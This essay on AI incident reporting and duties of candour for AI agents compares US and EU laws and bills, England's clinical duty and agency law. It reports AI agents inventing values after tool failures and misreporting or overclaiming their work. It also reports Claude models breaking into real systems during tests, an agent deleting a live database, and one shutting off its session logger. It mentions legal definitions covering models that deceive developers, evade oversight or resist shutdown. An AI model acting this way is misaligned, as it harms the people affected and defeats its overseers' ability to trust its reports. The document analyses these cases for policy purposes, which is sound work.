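- a "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
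- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision.

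The hospital agent that doubled a dose on a medication list fits none of these descriptions. Only one patient fell ill, and an agent that misreads a table while doing its assigned job is hardly out of control. If the patient had died in an EU country, the developer of the underlying model would probably have had to report the death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. California law would not have required the developer to report it even if the patient had died there.

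New York adopted the same definition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original RAISE Act too vague, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. New York's deadline is shorter, though, at 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), that period can start as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for its investigation to finish before reporting.

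Penalties in both states apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller ones must also report. A $1 million fine is far more than the £2,500 an English hospital risks for not telling a patient, but it is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

### The bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps most of California's definition but drops the requirement that someone be hurt when a model's weights are stolen or a developer loses control of it. The bill would also replace the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the laws the bill targets as California's, New York's and a similar one in Illinois. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

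The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced on 25 June according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), has a much broader trigger. Developers would have to report a model that tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators or resist being shut down. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck, or somebody outside the company, prevented a serious danger to the public.

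A government department can use reports of near misses to prevent accidents. Robert Francis objected to including near misses in the English duty of candour because hearing about them would upset patients, but this objection does not apply to reports to a department.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. At least 11 other AI bills may be ahead of it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that 11 had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

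### Why the people affected may never hear

None of these five measures requires anyone to tell the person harmed. California's reporting form covers the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but not who was hurt. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027. New York has similar rules, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) states that the RAISE Act gives nobody a right to sue over a violation.

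California's law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can comply by saying nothing to the victim.

Other laws require organisations to tell people about only particular kinds of harm. Under EU and UK data protection law, an organisation must inform the people affected when a breach of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk. A supplier that handles the data must report the breach to the organisation, so that the organisation can inform them. If a hospital's AI agent emailed a patient's medical records to a stranger, the hospital would probably have to tell the patient under this law. If the agent doubled the patient's dose, his right to an explanation would come from the clinical duty of candour, and only if the harm was serious enough. A bank customer or tenant who loses money because of an AI error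 has no equivalent general right to an explanation.

### Confidentiality and protection for those who report

AI companies want narrow reporting duties and confidential ways to share safety problems. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in May 2026 that companies will not share these problems if doing so could lead to a fine or lawsuit, or help a competitor. It wants the law to define reportable incidents narrowly and leave the sharing of near misses voluntary. It also thinks that reports will be unreliable if officials expect a full explanation of the cause by a short deadline.

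The last point is reasonable, and the New York law deals with it by letting developers amend their reports. The case for tight definitions resembles the Medical Protection Society's case against a broad duty for English hospitals. Tight definitions spare regulators many trivial reports, but a definition that starts at 50 casualties also excludes failures that injure people one at a time, as most medical errors do.

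The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers extensive legal protection when they report failures. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit or prosecution. Governments could use the information to enforce the reporting duty or prevent a danger to the public, but not otherwise to regulate or punish the developer. Victims could still sue if they had evidence from another source, but they might not know to look for it, because the report would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

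England's "safe space" for healthcare safety investigations protects witnesses in a similar way, but the hospital still has to tell the patient what it knows. The American bill provides confidentiality but doesn't impose a similar duty to disclose.

Critics of the industry have focused on what the government learns. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants developers to report incidents promptly and the law to protect whistleblowers. Under the plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, either a report or a whistleblower's disclosure could lead officials to examine the company. But the plan would keep developers' regular filings on automated AI research confidential, and it includes no duty to tell victims.

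California already protects AI company employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or poses a catastrophic danger. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

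These protections do not cover an engineer who tells an injured customer what went wrong. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions none.

### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic publicly disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings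 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

The disclosures came soon after the AI company Hugging Face reported a break-in in July. The developer responsible published its own account five days later. The case may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, or at least made silence riskier. Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in August, and Google confirmed the same of its Gemini model in September.

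California's law probably did not require Anthropic to report any of the four incidents. Nobody appears to have been injured, the damage was far less than $1 billion, and the models had not deceived their developer, since they concealed nothing. The FRONTIER Act might have required a report within 72 hours because it covers any loss of control, but it does not define "loss of control". The AI Incident Reporting Act covers a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems, but it exempts some behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. A developer could argue that a hacking test is designed to provoke such attempts.

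Anthropic therefore seems to have disclosed more than the law required, which counts in its favour. But it was investigating its own product and judging its own conduct, as Michigan's hospitals do when they review an injury. UK government testers provided a partial check by reporting an incident that is not among the four.

A public announcement also differs from disclosure to the victim. The owner of a small system might never read it, or might not realise that it describes a break-in to their own system. The equivalent of clinical candour would be a direct message to each owner explaining what the model did, and none of the AI laws in force required one.

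### A missed tumour in an English hospital

Suppose a 61-year-old woman has a chest scan at an NHS hospital in March. An AI tool that marks suspicious spots for the radiologist marks nothing on her scan. The radiologist, who has a long list to get through, agrees the scan is clear. The following January the woman starts coughing up blood, and a second scan shows a lung tumour that has spread. It was faintly visible on the March scan, and surgeons could probably have removed it then.

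Regulation 20 requires the hospital to be open with the patient about the error, and the radiologist's professional code requires the same of him. Neither rule applies to the company that made the tool, because Regulation 20 binds only registered care providers and the code binds only individual professionals. The hospital's duty applies even if it was not at fault, so it cannot avoid telling the patient by blaming the software.

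The harm is clearly serious enough. On the better reading of the rule, the miss was also "unintended or unexpected", although a manager could call it an expected limitation if the manufacturer says that its tool misses five tumours in every 100. The purpose of the scan was to find a tumour if there was one, and a known error rate does not mean that anybody intended to miss hers.

Somebody has to recognise an error before anyone can report it. The doctor who reads the January scan would have to open the earlier one from March, notice the faint shadow and decide whether a competent radiologist should have seen it. NHS breast screening units routinely re-examine the earlier mammograms of women whose cancer appears between screening appointments. Without a similar review, everyone may assume that the woman's tumour grew quickly.

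AI can make the error harder to recognise. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of looking carefully for oneself. In its example, a junior doctor in a busy emergency department follows a tool's wrong advice about a patient with chest pain. She believes the tool is more accurate than the average heart specialist, so overruling it may feel like overruling a senior colleague. Whoever reviews the March scan could trust the software in the same way. If they run the scan through it again, it will probably still mark nothing.

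If the hospital does recognise the error, it must tell the woman everything it knows, which should include that the software marked nothing. It can tell her this only if it kept a record of the software's output. Otherwise she may be told "we missed it" and never learn that AI was involved.

The patient would then have to work out whom to sue. Holm and colleagues note that she could have a claim against the hospital as the doctor's employer, against the hospital for running an unsafe system, or against the developer, and that finding out who was at fault could be slow and expensive. They think this strengthens the case for no-fault compensation like New Zealand's, where patients with an unexpected treatment injury receive payments without having to prove negligence. Such schemes are also supposed to make it easier for staff to report errors. The usual objection is that they cost more, because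 many more patients qualify.

### What the manufacturer must report

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI tools of this kind as medical devices. Under rules that took effect in June 2025, a manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. Indirect harm counts, including harm from a missed or late diagnosis. The manufacturer might argue that a miss within the tool's stated error rate is not a malfunction. If so, the woman's tumour would matter to the regulator only as part of a trend.

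The manufacturer also has to find out about the miss, usually from the hospital. NHS staff can report a faulty device through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but the law does not require them to. US federal rules give hospitals 10 working days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. Hospitals must tell the manufacturer in either case, and must also tell the Food and Drug Administration about a death. Neither country's device rules require anyone to tell the patient.

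Suppose instead that the manufacturer is the first to discover, in June, that a software update made the tool miss tumours close to the heart on images from one make of scanner. It reports this to the MHRA and sends hospitals a safety notice with a corrected version. It probably does not know who the patients are, so only the hospitals can find them.

The woman's hospital installs the correction the same week. To find out whether the fault had affected anyone, it would have to re-read perhaps 4,000 old scans, and it is already short of radiologists. A general software warning does not make the hospital aware that her scan was misread, so it does not trigger the Regulation 20 procedure. The manufacturer will have met its reporting duty, but if nobody re-reads the scans, the hospital may have no incident to disclose. The woman will then find out about her tumour in January, when she could have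 been treated earlier if she had been told in June.

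## How a duty of candour for AI systems would work

No AI law imposes a duty of candour, but American law has long placed a similar one on people who act for others.

### What a human agent must tell the principal

In law, an agent is somebody, such as a lawyer or estate agent, who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) takes the agent's duties from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that courts treat as authoritative. An agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or if they matter to the agent's duties. These facts include the agent's own breaches. If the two later disagree about what the agent disclosed, the agent has to show that it disclosed enough.

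Suppose a letting agent forgets to renew the insurance on a landlord's flat and notices a month later, before anything has happened to the flat. Agency law requires her to tell the landlord, even though she could quietly renew the policy. The English clinical duty is narrower. It requires harm and starts only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, whereas agency law also covers what an agent "should know", which can include facts that a careful agent would have discovered. But the letting agent owes this duty only to the landlord, even if the lapse also put the tenant at risk. A rule copied from agency law would therefore protect a pharmacist who uses an AI agent but not the patient.

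An AI agent cannot owe this duty, because under the Restatement an agent must be a person or organisation that can hold rights and obligations. Kolt uses the law of agency to work out what new rules should achieve, and does not ask courts to apply it directly to software. He thinks it reasonable to require AI agents to give users material information. Such a requirement would be difficult to apply, because nobody can yet say with confidence what an AI agent "knows", let alone what it "should know".

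Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that current systems cannot reliably meet the duty, because it presupposes an agent that can judge what it knows, explain how it reached a conclusion and keep track of what it has done. They describe an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a memory file, but they were still in the conversation it was working from. The researcher got a false account even though the agent was not trying to deceive anyone. Cheong and colleagues conclude that a duty that tests a human agent's judgement becomes "a design specification" when the agent is software, because somebody has to build in every safeguard beforehand.

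Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also use the word "specification", but more hopefully. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and would let engineers do both by whatever technical means work. They warn against treating software as a legal person, because companies would use that status to escape responsibility. After its chatbot promised a customer a price that the airline did not want to offer, Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

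Desai and Riedl use "disclosure" to mean telling a third party, such as a restaurant, that it is dealing with an AI agent. They do not propose a duty to report errors, but they do want agents to explain their choices so that users can reverse bad ones, which would bring some errors to light.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. The evidence that Cheong and colleagues collect shows that a duty of candour would often fail if it relied on a system's knowledge of itself. It does not rule out companies building systems whose errors come to light in other ways, and both papers would hold companies responsible for doing so.

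### A duty on companies or a rule for the model

The law could require companies to supply systems that report their errors. Alternatively, developers could train the model to follow a rule of conduct, such as telling the user about any mistake it notices. Lange wants both a legal duty on the developer and a system that is candid in conversation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell have already argued for holding the company responsible for what a model says. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, they argue that providers should have to reduce the plausible falsehoods their models produce.

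A rule trained into a model can cover mistakes that no engineer foresaw. For example, a model that detects on page 40 of a file that it misread page 3 can report the error, even if nobody wrote a check for it. But training does not reliably carry over to new situations, and no court can enforce the rule against the model.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) shows that a company can meet part of its duty through ordinary engineering. The study examined what agents do when a tool they rely on, such as a database search, fails. In 10–25% of cases, depending on their instructions, they made up a value or invented a reason for not giving one. This happened mostly when nothing in the tool's reply signalled the failure. Agents that received a clear failure message reported it honestly. Adding one sentence to the instructions, naming a failure state the agent could report, cut dishonest answers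 roughly tenfold. The researchers also audited nine commercial sets of instructions, and none told the agent what to do when a tool failed.

If the hospital's agent cannot reach the ward's records, a one-sentence error message may determine whether it admits the problem or invents a dose. The message costs the developer almost nothing to include, and American negligence law might already penalise leaving it out. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A court could reason the same way about a missing error message, though none appears to have done so.

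Software around the model can also force a disclosure that the model would not make. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of how much AI agents should reveal in negotiations, suggests enforcing mandatory disclosures in this software, whatever the model has learned. In the hospital, a simple program could compare each medication list with the prescription and alert the pharmacist to any difference.

The most sensible law would bind the companies and let them use a trained rule as one of several ways to comply. If the law required only a trained rule, a developer could point to its training documents after an accident and claim that it had complied.

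### The six questions answered for an AI agent

Consider again the hospital agent that prepares medication lists and doubles a dose. A workable duty might look like this.

1. **Who owes it?** The developer would have to supply a system that checks its work, reports the errors it finds and keeps a record of its actions. The hospital would have to keep those functions switched on, make somebody responsible for reading the reports, and tell patients. Kolt would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to remedy it, which supports this split. Only the developer can retrain the model, and only the hospital knows who the patients are. AI agents can also pass work to other agents, and Kolt asks whether those should report to the agent that engaged them or also to the human. They should do both, since a report that reaches only another program may go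 no further.

2. **What triggers it?** The trigger would be evidence that the agent's work contains an error, or that its account of the work is false, and that this has harmed somebody or still could. As in England, fault would not matter. Evidence in the agent's logs would count even if the model had not noticed it, which is a practical substitute for "should know".

3. **Who must be told?** The agent tells the user, and the operator tells anyone else affected. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly documented incidents and found that the person harmed had often never used the agent. In one, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the place. The stranger had no way of knowing why.

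4. **What must the speaker say, and when?** The report should identify the task, what the agent did, whom it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and what is still uncertain. It should come before anybody relies on the mistake. In 152 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, nobody noticed the error until it had affected later actions or people. Sometimes even an immediate report comes too late: one coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Desai and Riedl therefore suggest that agents explain how they have understood an instruction before doing anything irreversible. That is asking permission rather than admitting an error, but it gives the user a chance to prevent one.

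5. **What protection does the speaker get?** A model needs training in which an admission never scores worse than a hidden error. The hospital's staff need assurance that they will not lose their jobs for passing on the agent's reports. Companies will want some legal protection too, which is harder to justify.

6. **What follows a breach?** A regulator would fine a company for switching off the reports, destroying logs or withholding a confirmed error from the person harmed. It would not fine the company for each error the agent missed, because every agent will miss some. It could order the company to withdraw an agent that missed too many.

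### When most reports are false alarms

An agent can also report errors it has not made. Suppose the hospital's agent prepares 10,000 medication lists, 200 of which contain a harmful error. It reports 80% of those errors, but also wrongly reports 5% of the other lists. These numbers are invented, though the 5% is close to the 4.7% false-alarm rate of the "honest persona" described earlier.

| | Agent reports an error | Agent reports nothing | Total |
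|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with a harmful error | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Lists without one | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 reports are right, or about one in four. The agent is wrong about a small share of the good lists, but there are 49 times as many good lists as bad ones. If *e* is the share of lists with an error, *h* the share of errors the agent reports and *f* its false-report rate, the share of reports that are right is

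*eh* ÷ [*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

At a false-report rate of 1%, the agent makes 98 false reports, and 62% of its reports are right. Catching more errors helps much less than lowering the false-report rate. If the agent caught all 200 errors but still wrongly reported 5% of the good lists, only 29% of its reports would be right.

Limiting the duty to the most serious errors might not help either. Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 lists contain an error that could kill. With the same 80% detection rate and a false-report rate of 1%, the agent would make 16 true reports and about 100 false ones, so only 14% of its reports would be correct. The limit would reduce false reports only if the agent also became less likely to make them.

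Whether it is good enough for one in four reports to be correct depends on who receives them. If the pharmacist needs five minutes to check a list, checking all 10,000 would take her 833 hours. If she checked only the 650 that the agent reported, she would find 160 of the 200 errors in 54 hours, so she might find the agent very useful. But if the hospital sent every report straight to the patient, 490 people would hear about an error that never happened, and some might stop taking medicine they need.

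The duty therefore needs two triggers. A suspected error should be enough for the agent to tell the pharmacist, but the hospital should normally confirm it before telling the patient. A second program could do part of the confirmation by comparing each reported list with the original prescription. If it kept 95% of the true reports and dismissed 90% of the false ones, 152 true reports and 49 false ones would remain, so about three in four would be right. This works only if the two programs make different mistakes. If both misread the same table, the second will wrongly dismiss true reports.

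Confirming a report must not become an excuse for delay. If the patient is already at home taking a double dose, the pharmacist should call him at once and say she is still checking. The law could also set a deadline of a day or two for confirming a report, which is realistic when the check takes five minutes.

### Errors the model does not notice

An agent cannot report an error it has not noticed, and agents overlook many. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the reasoning of software-writing agents overlooked the error in 76% of cases. The agents still completed 72% of their tasks, because a failing test or an error message often exposed the mistake. Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but completed only 19% of their tasks, because they received far less feedback from their surroundings.

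This objection is serious if the duty begins only when the model detects an error, but much weaker if companies have to provide the tests. A program can check whether a dose on a list matches the prescription without relying on the model.

Other work has no such test. If the agent summarises a patient's medical history and omits an old allergy that one doctor mentioned in a letter, there may be nothing to compare the summary with. A duty of candour would do little for that patient, and the hospital would still need somebody to read the letters.

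### Nobody to shame or fine

Agency law relies on human agents having something to lose. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that people who act for others can face financial and even criminal penalties, whereas software cannot. Cheong and colleagues add that an AI agent has no reputation or income to protect. Giving it either would be unwise. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that a program built to care about its own money would have the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

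Training can partly replace penalties for an AI system, because it makes low-scoring behaviour less likely. Fines can give the developer a reason to train the system to be candid.

The weak point of such a duty is that candour could lose a developer business. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The weaker agent admitted failure 142 times and the stronger one never did, yet 64 of the stronger agent's 331 claims to have finished a task were false. The weaker agent was even less reliable when it claimed success, with 118 of 214 claims false, despite its many admissions. A customer therefore cannot judge an agent's honesty from its admissions or its claims of success. If customers choose the agent that admits least, a developer that trains for candour will lose business unless somebody publishes independently measured rates of false claims.

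### Reports as evidence

Kierans and colleagues argue that good safety records can reduce a responsible developer's liability, although developers may fear that every error report will help somebody sue them. Their paper cites research on the nuclear industry, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability.

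That is only partly reassuring, because a report that a company's agent doubled a patient's dose helps the patient's case against the company, unlike records that show careful management, which help the company defend itself. In Pennsylvania, malpractice claims that followed a written disclosure cost one hospital group more than other claims, though disclosure may not have been the reason.

One compromise would bar the report from being used in court as proof of fault but give the injured person access to the logs. This resembles the English rule, which protects a hospital's apology but not the facts. However, companies would still have a reason to keep poor logs. One answer is to shift the burden of proof to defendants who control the evidence, which Cheong and colleagues discuss. A company without logs would then have to prove that its agent did not cause the harm, so destroying the record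 would no longer be the safe choice.

### Formulaic warnings

An AI system could comply most easily by printing "This list may contain errors" on every medication list. The warning would be true, but it wouldn't help the pharmacist find an error. In the invented example, these warnings would amount to 10,000 reports, of which 2% would be right. The law should not count a general warning as a report. A report should have to identify the list, the drug and the suspected mistake, so that the pharmacist knows what to check.

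Standard wording is sometimes useful. The extra sentence in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* made agents use a fixed flag that an operator could find with a simple text search. A fixed format suits a program or a busy pharmacist, but the patient needs an explanation from a person who can answer questions, as the complaints about template letters in England showed.

Too many specific reports can be almost as bad as a general warning. Desai and Riedl note that asking users to confirm every action may frustrate them, and Wang and colleagues warn that people can start to approve actions without reviewing them. The limit on false reports therefore matters as much as the requirement to report, and a regulator should measure compliance with both.

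### Checking compliance without the model's word

An agent's account of its work may be false, so a regulator needs other evidence. The regulator could check a random sample of finished work, but this is inefficient when errors are rare. In the example, the agent missed 40 errors among the 9,350 lists it did not report, so a random sample of 500 of those lists would contain about two of the errors.

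Planting errors is a faster way to test an agent's candour. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks with hidden defects and recorded which required files each agent opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss the planted defects in incomplete runs than in runs where they opened every file.

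A hospital could do something similar with copies of old cases. It might put a wrong dose into 100 of the agent's finished lists, mix them with 1,000 correct ones, and give the agent the original prescriptions. If the agent reported 80 of the planted errors, its true reporting rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. If it also wrongly reported 10 of the correct lists, its false-report rate would be about 1%. The test should also include errors the agent made itself, because a model might be more likely to report a mistake someone else inserted.

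Logs make it possible to check reports during ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites advice from Tang and colleagues to tie an agent's reports to a record of its commands, a comparison of files before and after, and checks on the state of the system. The system checks are necessary because a record of commands may not show what they achieved. In 213 of the Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent had misdescribed the system it was working in. The paper on coding agents adds that a report can be wrong even when the task succeeds, so a regulator cannot infer honesty from good results.

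A program can check compliance with some duties by looking for specific events. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain on a user's behalf, does this for five duties from agency law, including candour. For example, it counts the times an agent misreports an offer to its own user. A hospital could similarly search for cases in which the log shows 10 milligrams but the agent told the pharmacist 5.

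The agent must not be able to alter the log. One of the agents in *Locating Hidden Failures* shut down the program recording its session, and the benchmark still counted the task as solved. Cheong and colleagues point out that companies design today's logs to help engineers fix faults. Such logs may not show which company's instructions caused an agent to act as it did, which a court would need to know.

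A second AI system could read the logs, since no human could keep up with them. Kolt thinks this is promising but warns that the monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent it watches. A regulator would also have to test the monitor with planted errors.

Desai and Riedl suggest that a law could protect companies from liability, through a safe harbour, if they pass rigorous tests. This would reward developers for building candid systems before anything goes wrong. It would also tempt them to train their models on the test, and *Loyal Agents* notes the need for mandatory-disclosure cases that developers have not trained on. A regulator would have to keep its cases secret, replace them regularly, and repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.
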